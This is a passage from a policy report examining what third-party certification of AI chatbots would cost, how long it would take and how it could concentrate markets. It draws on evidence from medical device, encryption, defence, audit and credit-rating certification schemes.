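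These figures are compliance costs, not the price of a certificate, and most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. The evidence on the cost of outside audits comes mainly from what interested parties told the US government. NTIA recorded the Chamber of Commerce's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit and the Certification Working Group's view that the costs are modest compared with those of developing the system. Both claims can be true, depending on the developer.

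A management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 should cost much less, because certifiers generally charge by the auditor day and the number of days depends largely on headcount. They usually quote each customer separately, so there is no standard price. Nobody will know what California's IVOs charge until the first ones open.

Early certification can also cost more. In its 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act, the European Commission warned that delays in designating assessors and a lack of standards could significantly increase compliance costs. Three older certification schemes had similar problems and are better documented.

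### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires a notified body to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. It also made manufacturers obtain new certificates for devices already on sale under older rules. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* described how notified bodies had far more work than they could handle. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for moving old devices to the new rules from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided the manufacturer applied in time.

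The table gives running totals from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys the notified bodies for the Commission.

| Date | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| June 2023 | 13,177 | 3,899 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
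| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the columns does not mean that 15,000 devices are waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates, and the application total includes refused and withdrawn applications and requests to change existing certificates. A few notified bodies also changed how they count. The survey is more reliable on the rate of certification. Notified bodies issued about 5,200 certificates in the year to February 2025 and about 5,800 in the following year.

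For a certificate covering both the product and the company's quality system, 51% of notified bodies said they took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, 31% took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer. For the quality system alone, 62% took 13 to 18 months. In about two-thirds of cases the company had already waited up to two months for the contract.

A shortage of assessors caused a large part of the delay in the early years, but on average the manufacturer accounted for 58% of the time and the notified body for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025). The notified body's share of an 18-month certification would be about seven and a half months. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half the applications they received were complete. A shortage of their own resources made up only about 6% of the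 reasons they gave for refusing applications, although an overloaded body may well turn companies away before they apply.

Certification fees are harder to determine than certification times. The regulation requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but these are typically hourly or daily rates, so a manufacturer doesn't know the total until the work is well under way. An AI regulator could get better information by making certifiers publish what customers of different sizes paid.

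A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules (reported in RAPS, *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, 2026). Some of the withdrawn products may have been poor ones that the rules were meant to remove, but a count of withdrawals doesn't show how many were good products that sold too few units to cover the cost of a certificate.

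### Encryption modules

US federal agencies must protect sensitive information with encryption modules (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) that meet a government standard. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the laboratory's report. A regulator that had accredited laboratories test chatbots but made the final decision itself would be running a similar system.

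The government's review has been the bottleneck. SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* (2013) reported that the queue had already reached ten months in October 2013. In June 2022, NIST (2022) acknowledged a "significant backlog". The programme had just begun accepting modules under a new standard, FIPS 140-3, and had validated only 19 of them by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* (2024). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the whole process at 18 to 30 months and $200,000 or more, including NIST's fee and the cost of the laboratory and consultants.

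NIST reduced the queue partly by reviewing some modules less rigorously. Modules submitted before 2024 could receive interim certificates, which gave reduced assurance and lasted two years instead of five, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* (2024). The laboratory atsec thought the queue had improved a lot. Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, disagreed that interim certificates had made much difference and estimated 13 to 15 months for a simple software module. He also reported that reviewers would now examine only parts of some modules, with the aim of clearing the queue by mid-2026.

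They seem to have come close. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 182 modules on 24 November, and named 174 of them. Only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, eight of them for less than four weeks. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, although a module also stays in this category if its laboratory has not paid NIST's fee. Another 72 were under review, and 50 were waiting for the laboratory to deal with reviewers' comments.

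Certification can take months even when the queue is short. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, after its laboratory had finished testing. Six months later, NIST listed it at the stage where reviewers consider replies to their comments. In that time, a chatbot developer that released a new model every three months would have released two more.

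### Defence contractors

The most useful cost figures come from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Department of Defense's check that contractors protect sensitive information. Some contractors could assess themselves, and others would have needed an outside assessor from 10 November 2026. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published by the department under its additional name, the Department of War, announced on 13 July that it was suspending the outside assessments, citing the cost to small businesses.

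MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports estimates by the Small Business Administration, a US government agency, of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself. A small business might therefore spend about two-thirds of the larger figure even without an outside assessor. The difference, about $205,200, is a rough price for the outside assessment and the extra preparation it requires. It is rough because companies that need an outside assessor may also handle more sensitive information, which costs more to protect.

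Actual quotes can be lower. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told a congressional hearing in November that it was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare, pay an assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is still about $40,000 per employee. He wanted the government to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would need the certificate, rather than lower the standard. Triggers in AI testing serve the same purpose.

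In 2026, people in the industry disagreed about whether there were enough CMMC assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, May 2026) reported that experts blamed a shortage for long waits and high costs. Summit 7 argued the opposite in *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026). It assumed that a team of two assessors completes two assessments a month and that a separate assessor checks the quality of every four assessments. On those assumptions, the 759 certified assessors in March 2026 could have completed about 600 assessments a month. Assessors issued about 178 certificates that month (Secureframe, 2026).

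The number of assessors had more than doubled since February 2025, when ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) put it at 314. Secureframe reported that in February 2026 the number of assessors grew by 9% while new certificates fell by 43%. Both companies sell help preparing for assessments, so they have a reason to say that contractors aren't ready. The capacity estimate also assumes that all 759 people worked on assessments full time. Even if only half did, they could have handled more assessments than were taking place. The medical device figures also suggest that much of the delay comes from applicants.

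On 3 September the department ordered contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirement from existing contracts and open tenders, while the self-assessments and security rules stayed in force. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said compliance is a check at one point in time and does not amount to security. In October a task force set out short- and medium-term changes to the scheme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). By then some companies had spent years preparing for a deadline that never arrived. A regulator that announces certification before it knows the cost may put AI start-ups in the same position.

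### Outside reviewers who were meant to save time

In 1997 Congress created a programme to speed up FDA clearance of medical devices. A manufacturer whose device is similar to one already on the market can send its application to an accredited private reviewer and pay the reviewer instead of the FDA. The reviewer does the main review and makes a recommendation, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives the results by fiscal year, which begins in October.

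| Fiscal year | Applications accepted | Average days with the outside reviewer | Average days with the FDA | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 128 | 31 | 158 |
| 2024 | 68 | 121 | 29 | 149 |
| 2025 | 67 | 101 | 41 | 141 |
| 2026, first half | 43 | 90 | 17 | 106 |

The time with the reviewer includes the time manufacturers spent correcting their applications. The 2026 figures will look worse by the end of the year, because they cover only the 28 applications already decided, and the slow ones are still pending.

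The FDA decided between 71% and 90% of these cases within its 30 days, depending on the year, but manufacturers care about the total time. The outside route took 149 days in fiscal 2024, even though it handles only low- and moderate-risk devices, which should be easier. For ordinary applications that year, the FDA's goal was an average of about 124 days, which it missed, according to its report to Congress. The programme has therefore moved work out of the FDA without clearly getting devices to market sooner.

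Manufacturers seem to have reached the same conclusion, since only 14% of eligible applications go to outside reviewers, according to In Compliance's *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices*. These reviews have become faster, however. In Compliance reported that, in data covering fiscal 2020, applications spent an average of 127 to 154 days with the reviewer before reaching the FDA. Since 2023, the average has been 74 to 102 days.

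The FDA still has to check the reviewers' work. Reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 applications that had reached a final outcome by March 2026. The agency cleared 203 and rejected nine, and most of the others were withdrawn. It asked for more information 64 times, about once for every four applications. Reviewers probably send weak applications back to the manufacturer before filing them, so the unanimous recommendations don't prove that they are lenient. But an AI regulator that planned to accept certificates without checking them would be relying on assessors more than the FDA does after nearly thirty years.

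### What open tests and hidden sets cost

Computing is a small part of the cost of a test like VERA-MH, whose conversations are short. If the simulated user, the chatbot and the automatic grader together cost a dollar per conversation, which is probably high, 3,000 conversations cost $3,000. Tests of agents cost much more. ARC Prize's most expensive run of Astra cost about $50,000, so five runs at that price would cost $250,000.

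People are the larger expense. Before a developer can rely on an automatic grader, two clinicians should each read perhaps 500 conversations to see whether it agrees with them. At 15 minutes per conversation, that takes 250 hours and costs $37,500 if clinicians charge $150 an hour. The developer can then reuse the grader for later versions of the chatbot, so a retest costs little more than the computing.

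A hidden set costs more because someone has to write cases that nobody has seen. At one hour per case, 300 simulated users cost $45,000 and a set of 585 costs about $88,000. If each case took 11 hours, as the problems in Meta's GIM test did, the larger set would cost nearly $1 million. Replacing a third of it every year would cost about $29,000 at one hour per case and $320,000 at 11 hours.

Ten developers could share that cost if an enclave kept the set secret, but nobody has published a price for setting up an enclave. The three-person panel described earlier would cost about $43,000 per chatbot for 285 hours of reading.

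### A $200,000 bill for two developers

The estimates for defence contractors put the extra cost of an outside assessment at about $200,000, and ABI Research gave a similar minimum for an encryption module. If certifying a chatbot cost the same, a start-up with annual revenue of $2 million would spend 10% of it on the certificate, and a company with revenue of $2 billion would spend 0.01%.

Suppose each company launches a chatbot and makes three major updates to the model in the same year. Portfolio Adviser noted that the Commission's first draft of the AI Act required developers to update the conformity assessment after substantial changes. The table compares the arrangements for the suicide-risk claim alone. It uses the costs above and assumes that ten developers share a hidden set of 300 cases.

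| What the developer pays for in one year | Cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test of all four versions | $49,500 | 2.5% | 0.002% |
| The same, plus an independent check of the first version | $97,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| The same, plus an independent check of every version | $225,000 | 11% | 0.01% |
| Certificate for the first version only | $200,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
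| Certificate, with each update at a third of the price | $400,000 | 20% | 0.02% |
| Certificate, with each update at full price | $800,000 | 40% | 0.04% |

The number of versions checked affects the cost as much as the type of check does. An independent check of every version costs slightly more than certifying the first and leaving the rest unchecked. The comparison also understates the relative cost of testing, because a certificate would probably cover several requirements and the test covers one claim. A developer with ten safety claims to support might spend close to $500,000 on open tests, although it could save some of that by reusing the same clinicians and software.

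Medical device certification shows that updates are a significant expense. About 9,700 of the 32,898 applications to notified bodies were for changes to existing certificates, and only 53% of all certificates were first-time ones. Under the AI Act, developers can limit this expense by planning changes and documenting them in the original assessment, because such changes do not count as substantial. That will help with routine retraining on new data, but few developers can describe their next model a year in advance.

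Waiting can cost more than either the certificate or the tests. If the start-up employs ten people at $15,000 a month each, a six-month wait before it can sell anything costs $900,000 in pay, more than the full price of four certificates. A wait of 18 months, common for medical devices, would cost $2.7 million. The large company can pay its staff from sales of its other products while it waits. The start-up would save money by using an assessor who charges twice as much but finishes three months sooner, because three months of pay comes to $450,000.

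### When a certificate saves money

Supporters of certification reply that it can replace other costs. A company that sells a chatbot to hospitals may have to answer a long questionnaire from each one, and a single certificate that all the hospitals accept would replace those questionnaires. If each questionnaire takes $5,000 worth of staff time, a $200,000 certificate pays for itself once 40 customers drop theirs, which is one in ten for a developer with 400 such customers. A developer that sells directly to the public would not save this money because it has no questionnaires to replace.

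The suspension of CMMC outside assessments offers a partial test of whether customers drop their own checks. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which only 23.3% of the main defence contractors said they were relaxing the certificate requirement for subcontractors, while 39.5% were still deciding. If these contractors had wanted the certificate only because the government required it, they should have stopped asking for it when the assessments were suspended. Three-quarters of all respondents saw value in the certificate beyond eligibility for contracts.

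That suggests buyers find a certificate useful. But the survey came from Redspin, which does CMMC assessments, and was taken within weeks of a suspension that many expected to be temporary. The reported results also don't show whether buyers who accept the certificate have stopped sending their own questionnaires. If they ask for both, certification adds to the cost. An AI regulator could find out by asking a sample of certified developers how many customer reviews they had before and after certification.

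Recognition of certificates abroad can save larger sums. If three countries each required a separate $200,000 certificate, a developer selling in all of them would pay $600,000, and an agreement to accept one another's certificates would cut that to $200,000. US and Canadian agencies already accept the same encryption certificates, and a notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan use the results of a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system.

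Those agreements work because the countries first settled on a common requirement, or on a way to cover each country's rules in one visit. AI has no equivalent for most safety claims. Part of the test for the suicide-risk claim would have to be local anyway, because a chatbot that responds well in English may miss a hint in Portuguese or send a user in Brazil to an American crisis line. Countries could share the assessment of the developer's records and procedures, which doesn't depend much on language, and each run their own test conversations.

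Countries that share a certificate also share its delays. When the encryption programme fell behind, companies selling to the Canadian government waited in the same queue as those selling to the American one. Recognition saves money only for companies that export. A start-up that sells in one country pays the full $200,000 whether or not other countries recognise its certificate.

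## Whether a few accredited bodies close the market

Accredited certification could reduce competition among both certifiers and AI developers. If only a few bodies are accredited, they could charge high fees and keep developers waiting. Small developers could also be driven out of the market, either because large ones can more easily afford a fixed cost, such as $200,000 per certificate, or because large ones wrote the standard. Either problem can occur without the other. A single public laboratory that tested every chatbot for free would have a monopoly on testing but would probably help start-ups. Fifty competing certifiers could still shut start-ups out if they all applied a standard that suited only the largest companies.

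### How a rule with one price for everyone can favour the largest company

Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the economic argument in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more, because the competitors then charge more, shrink or close. Unlike in a price war, the company does not have to lose money first and hope to win it back later.

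Suppose ten start-ups each have 5,000 customers who pay $100 a year for a chatbot, and each start-up keeps $30 per customer after costs. Each makes $150,000 a year. A large company sells a similar chatbot to a million people on the same terms. If a regulator then requires a $200,000 certificate every year, each start-up loses $50,000 a year and eventually closes, which leaves 50,000 people looking for another chatbot. The large company recovers the cost of its own certificate if it wins about 6,700 of them. If it wins half, it makes $550,000 a year more than it did before the rule.

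The argument depends on how close the small companies are to losing money. A fixed cost does not change what it costs to serve one more customer, so companies that survive it have little reason to raise their prices. If each start-up had been making $300,000, all ten would have paid the cost and stayed in the market, and the large company would just have made $200,000 less.

A certificate can also help small companies, which buyers are less likely to know than large ones. A hospital that would not buy a chatbot from an unknown five-person company might do so if an accredited body had examined it. In the example, each start-up would break even if the certificate increased its number of customers by a third, or about 1,700.

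Evidence from privacy law suggests that the harm to competition is real but can fade. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers. The law did not require certificates, and websites dropped the small suppliers by choice, so the study shows only that compliance worries can push customers towards large suppliers.

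### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US nonprofit whose founding partners include hospitals, insurers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Its leaders proposed a national network of medical AI testing laboratories in Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues' *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which the medical journal JAMA put online in December 2023. The laboratories would use shared methods and report how well each product worked for different patients and in different places. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the article also considered laboratories run by the government, companies or individual hospitals, and suggested starting with a small number that tried different approaches.

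By March 2024 CHAI had become more ambitious. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories that year and promised public report cards on the models they tested. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, supported the plan because his agency lacked the staff to police medical AI. Two federal health officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members.

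Start-ups and their investors objected within days. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran Mayo Clinic's technology business, expected major universities to host the laboratories. Many of those universities develop AI themselves or work with large technology companies. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Reader (2024) that reviewers could have products that compete directly with the ones they review. Shamim Nemati, of the University of California San Diego, instead wanted clinical trials under government regulation and testing outside large academic centres.

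CHAI replied that it would charge membership dues on a sliding scale and that small rural hospitals could run laboratories too. It also expected tests on existing patient records to cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals. Under its published plan, *Building Trust in Health AI*, laboratories would have been certified against ISO/IEC 17025, partly to keep out commercial conflicts of interest, and their results would have been made public.

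This did not satisfy four House Republicans, who wrote to the health department in late 2024 that they were particularly troubled by "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete", according to Fox, in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. One of them, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, which provides for licensed private assessors. He may therefore have objected in 2024 less to private assessors than to assessors who compete with the companies they assess.

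At a meeting in Las Vegas in October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations were still discussing who the laboratories' main customers were, who would pay for testing and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson was meanwhile telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

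Neither opened. Anderson dates the collapse of the idea to early 2025, but CHAI announced no change until June. It turned to helping hospitals manage the AI they already had, and began certifying companies it called "assurance resource providers". One of these, BeeKeeperAI, offered testing on heart-failure patients' records from two medical schools. Developers would pay for the tests and could decide whether to publish the results. One of the schools belongs to Mount Sinai, a health system that had invested in BeeKeeperAI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms, marking pivot point for health* reported that no developer had a model in the queue when the service opened.

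The sharpest attack came in October 2025, months after CHAI had given up on the laboratories. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, by then the FDA commissioner, accused the previous administration of handing a regulator's duties to a private group backed by large technology companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they promised not to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel", and Microsoft and Amazon left the group.

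Anderson replied that membership was voluntary, that 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups and that each company had only one seat in a working group. But the founding partners, including Google, also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

### Why the laboratories failed

Anderson's own explanation is that CHAI misjudged demand. It had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tests before a hospital bought a product, but found that they wanted help monitoring products already in use. He recalled a wealthy hospital spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. His explanation is believable, because a hospital's most practical question is whether a model works on its own patients, and a central laboratory cannot answer that. Califf himself argued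 that AI needs to be validated where it is used, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), and BeeKeeperAI's service could not test a model on a particular hospital's patients.

That explanation is also convenient for a chief executive, since it blames the failure on a reasonable guess. An executive who worked with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that the organisation rushed to define deliverables before members had agreed on what mattered most. Political opposition had also been building since the spring of 2024 and may have discouraged hospitals from joining, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the lack of customers.

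The episode is weak evidence that a few accredited bodies would close the market for AI products. No laboratory in the planned network tested a product, so nobody can know whether the laboratories would have overcharged start-ups or favoured their own inventions. Anderson counted at least 32 companies interested in doing the testing, so there was no obvious shortage of assessors. The plan had too few paying customers. A requirement to be tested would have supplied them, but it would also have given the laboratories the power that start-ups feared.

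The episode is better evidence about ownership. CHAI's critics made their case by pointing out that the likely hosts of its laboratories had products of their own, without having to show that any laboratory had been unfair. A conflict-of-interest policy did not reassure them. An AI regulator that accredited OpenAI's investors to test other companies' chatbots would have the same problem from the start.

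### The programmes that followed

Several organisations have since started smaller programmes. URAC, which accredits healthcare organisations, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, began theirs in September 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare. The American Heart Association has been working on a laboratory with the data company Dandelion Health. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US health systems, launched a certificate in June 2026 (Joint Commission, 2026).

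| Programme | What it examines | Who reaches the conclusion | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| URAC | How a developer or health system manages its AI | URAC | First three awards in August 2026 |
| Consumer Technology Association | Products that make predictions, but not generative AI | The developer, by its own declaration | Unknown, even to the association |
| American Heart Association | AI that makes predictions about heart and related disease | The laboratory | Still in development in early 2026 |
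| Joint Commission | How a hospital governs its use of AI | Joint Commission | First award in July 2026 |

*URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) lists Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx as the first recipients. URAC calls its award an accreditation, but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is a certificate, because URAC examines the developer or hospital itself.

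No organisation dominates this market so far, but there is a large gap in what it covers. Only the Heart Association's laboratory would have an outsider test how a product performs, and it covers one group of diseases. A hospital could not learn from any of the four whether a chatbot recognises suicidal patients. URAC's president, Shawn Griffin, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which few organisations seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators hesitate to require it while few organisations have it.

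One body could still come to dominate without anybody planning it. Health systems already rely on Joint Commission's accreditation to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, as TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* explains. Many will probably find it easiest to get their AI certificate from Joint Commission too. CHAI has also kept some influence over the requirements, because it presents its new guides to managing AI as a framework for earning that certificate (CHAI, 2026). CHAI could therefore end up shaping what hospitals ask of AI developers, even though it lost the argument over laboratories.

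### How few certifiers there are

Europe's medical device certifiers show that a market can have many certifiers and still be concentrated. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 notified bodies, which had issued 17,260 certificates under the current regulations by the end of 2025. Two had issued more than 1,000 each, six between 300 and 1,000, and 33 fewer than 300. Even if each of those 33 had issued 299, the top eight would account for about 43% of the total. Their real share is probably much higher, since the median body had issued 68.

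Certificates are a rough measure, because one can cover a single bandage and another a whole range of implants. But the survey gives a regulator a reason to count assessments as well as certifiers. A start-up may find that most certifiers on the official list do not handle its kind of product.

No certification body appears to have been designated under the EU's AI Act so far. The Commission must publish a list of designated bodies and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 35*, 2026), but no certifier seems to have announced a designation, including DEKRA (2026), which calls itself the first certification body accredited under the Act.

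Certifiers of medical devices may need a new designation before they can assess medical AI under the Act. Team-NB, their association, thinks designation could begin in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate certifiers and assess products before the rules apply in August 2028. It predicts bottlenecks, though its members would gain from a simpler route to designation.

Late standards would make a shortage of accredited bodies worse. Developers of biometric systems can't assess themselves without official standards or specifications, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). If neither is available in December 2027, when the rules for these systems take effect, the first one or two designated bodies could be the only ones in the market. The damage would be limited, because the Act lets developers of nearly all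 other listed high-risk systems assess themselves.

### Four firms and the world's largest companies

Financial auditing is the best-studied example of a market in which companies must buy an outside opinion from an approved firm. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audited 98% of US public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that the same four firms audited 97% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Small companies have far more choice. According to the 2008 report, smaller firms audited nearly 80% of the smallest US public companies.

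The effect on fees is less clear than those shares suggest. About 60% of the large companies that the Accountability Office surveyed considered competition insufficient. The office's statistical analysis found no sign that companies paid more in industries where auditors were more concentrated, and the office attributed most of the rise in fees to the extra work Congress required after the Enron scandal. But the four firms dominated every large industry, so the analysis could not show what fees would have been with eight firms.

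Researchers also disagree about whether the four largest firms do better audits. In 2011, Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang matched the large firms' clients with similar clients of smaller firms and found that most of the apparent difference in quality disappeared. In 2017, Mark DeFond, David Erkens and Jieying Zhang tried thousands of ways of matching clients and found that the large firms still had an advantage in most of them.

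A study of 42 countries by Jere Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey (2013) found that audited accounts were more reliable where the Big Four accounting firms together had a larger share of the market, but less reliable where one or two of the four dominated the others. If AI certification works the same way, a regulator should worry less about having only four certifiers than about one or two of them dominating the rest.

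Concentration may do its clearest harm by weakening enforcement. Five large audit firms became four in 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over Enron. Three years later KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing in selling tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million and close supervision. Many observers thought prosecutors were unwilling to risk leaving only three firms. Accreditation likewise relies on the threat of withdrawal, and that threat is weak if disqualifying one certifier would also void the certificates of half the country's chatbots.

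### Remedies, and the case for a few good certifiers

Open standards are the cheapest remedy. If the method, rubric and software are public, a new certifier does not have to invent its own, and a start-up can find out what it must do before it pays anyone. But a public standard can still favor some companies over others. The Consumer Technology Association tightened its step-counting standard for wearable devices after companies complained that it was too easy to meet. They may have cared about accuracy, or they may have wanted to exclude cheaper rivals that could pass only the easy version. Before adopting a requirement, a regulator should therefore ask small developers what it would cost them and large ones what harm it would prevent.

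Accrediting several bodies gives developers an alternative when one is slow or expensive, and lets a regulator suspend a bad one. The number of notified bodies for medical devices grew from 18 in 2020 to 52 by February 2026, so a small initial group can grow. But competition also lets developers look for the most lenient certifier. And if each certifier ran hidden tests with its own secret set of simulated users, nobody could compare the scores. One independent body could hold a single set while several certifiers competed to do everything else.

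Scaling fees to revenue would ease the start-ups' problem. In the earlier example, eleven certificates at $200,000 cost $2.2 million. If every company paid the same percentage of its revenue instead, each start-up would pay about $10,500 and the large company about $2.1 million. The large company would object, with some justification, that it was paying for its rivals' certificates. Scaling fees also wouldn't reduce the cost of preparing for certification.

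Public laboratories can serve developers who cannot afford private ones, as NIST does with its free face recognition tests. But they are monopolies too, and developers can be left waiting when a public reviewer falls behind, as the queues for encryption certificates show. They also need politicians willing to fund them, and O'Neill and Makary ruled out such funding for medical AI. In a modest version, a public laboratory would hold the hidden cases and test only companies below a certain size. Whoever does the testing, the regulator should refuse to accredit any body that sells a competing product or owns a share in a company that does.

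However, certifiers may only be able to maintain their expertise if there are few of them. Suppose a certifier needs ten specialists who each cost $200,000 a year, and half of every $200,000 fee goes towards paying them. It needs 20 customers a year to keep them. If 100 developers seek certificates, there is room for five such certifiers. If triggers send only 30 developers to an outside assessor, there is room for one, so a regulator that requires fewer outside checks may end up with fewer bodies to carry them out.

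UK audit inspections give some reason for caution about spreading work to smaller firms before they are ready for it. In its 2023–24 inspections, the audit regulator found that 38% of the BDO audits it examined and 44% of the Mazars audits needed no more than limited improvements, compared with about three-quarters across the six largest firms, a group that includes both. BDO and Mazars are the main challengers to the big four. The regulator examines only a handful of audits at each firm, so these figures can change a lot from year to year.

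Testing one chatbot for one safety claim may not require a very large firm, unlike auditing a bank with offices in 60 countries. An AI regulator could check this by preparing a chatbot with known faults, such as failing to ask about suicidal intent when a user writes in slang, and sending it to every accredited certifier without disclosing the faults. If small certifiers found as many faults as large ones, the regulator would have little reason to accept a market with only a few certifiers.

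## Whether the tested company should pay the tester

A certificate is worth something only if the certifier would refuse it to a paying customer that fails the test. Refusing costs the certifier a fee, and the threat of losing the customer is stronger when the customer can go to another certifier. Accrediting more certifiers fixes a shortage, but it can make each of them less independent.

### Shopping for a rating

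Credit rating agencies are the usual example of testers paid by the companies they test. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to grade the securities' safety. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl writes that when an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

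Rating shopping can mislead people even when every agency is honest. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate passes the hidden test of 300 conversations described earlier about one time in five. If five certifiers each run this test with their own hidden cases, a developer that tries all five has about a two in three chance of passing at least once, and it can show the regulator only a passing result.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro showed in a 2012 model that competition between agencies can make ratings less useful, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings of company bonds rose and became worse at predicting default. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues (2015) found that this link disappeared once they accounted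 for differences between industries. Neil Doherty and colleagues (2012) reported that when S&P began rating insurance companies, it set a higher standard than the established agency for a similar grade, and strong insurers sought its rating to prove their quality.

These results suggest that it matters who reads the certificate. Insurers' customers wanted to know which companies could pay claims in 20 years, so insurers had good reason to buy a strict rating. A hospital choosing a chatbot might also prefer a strict certifier. A developer that needs the certificate only to satisfy a regulator will prefer a quick and lenient certifier.

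### Scholl and Freedman on licensed verifiers

Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which proposed the licensed verifiers (IVOs). Freedman argues that leaving the technical checking to specialists would "insulate the facts" from politics. Fathom argues that AI is too complex for most regulators to check themselves. Freedman also acknowledged to CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under his model, a verifier that did this could lose its licence.

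Scholl replies that the rating agencies had official recognition too. An agency that turned down business lost market share at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. Scholl adds that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Customers may not demand strictness either. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but other people would bear much of the harm from unsafe AI, so some buyers may welcome a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer puts features first.

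Both writers accept that developers' money puts pressure on verifiers, but they disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence is strong enough to counter it. The threat is weaker when bad verdicts take longer to discover, so it is weakest for catastrophic risks. A government could find out within months that a verifier had certified chatbots that mishandled suicidal users, by sampling real conversations, but if the verifier certified a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the government might not discover the mistake until the attack.

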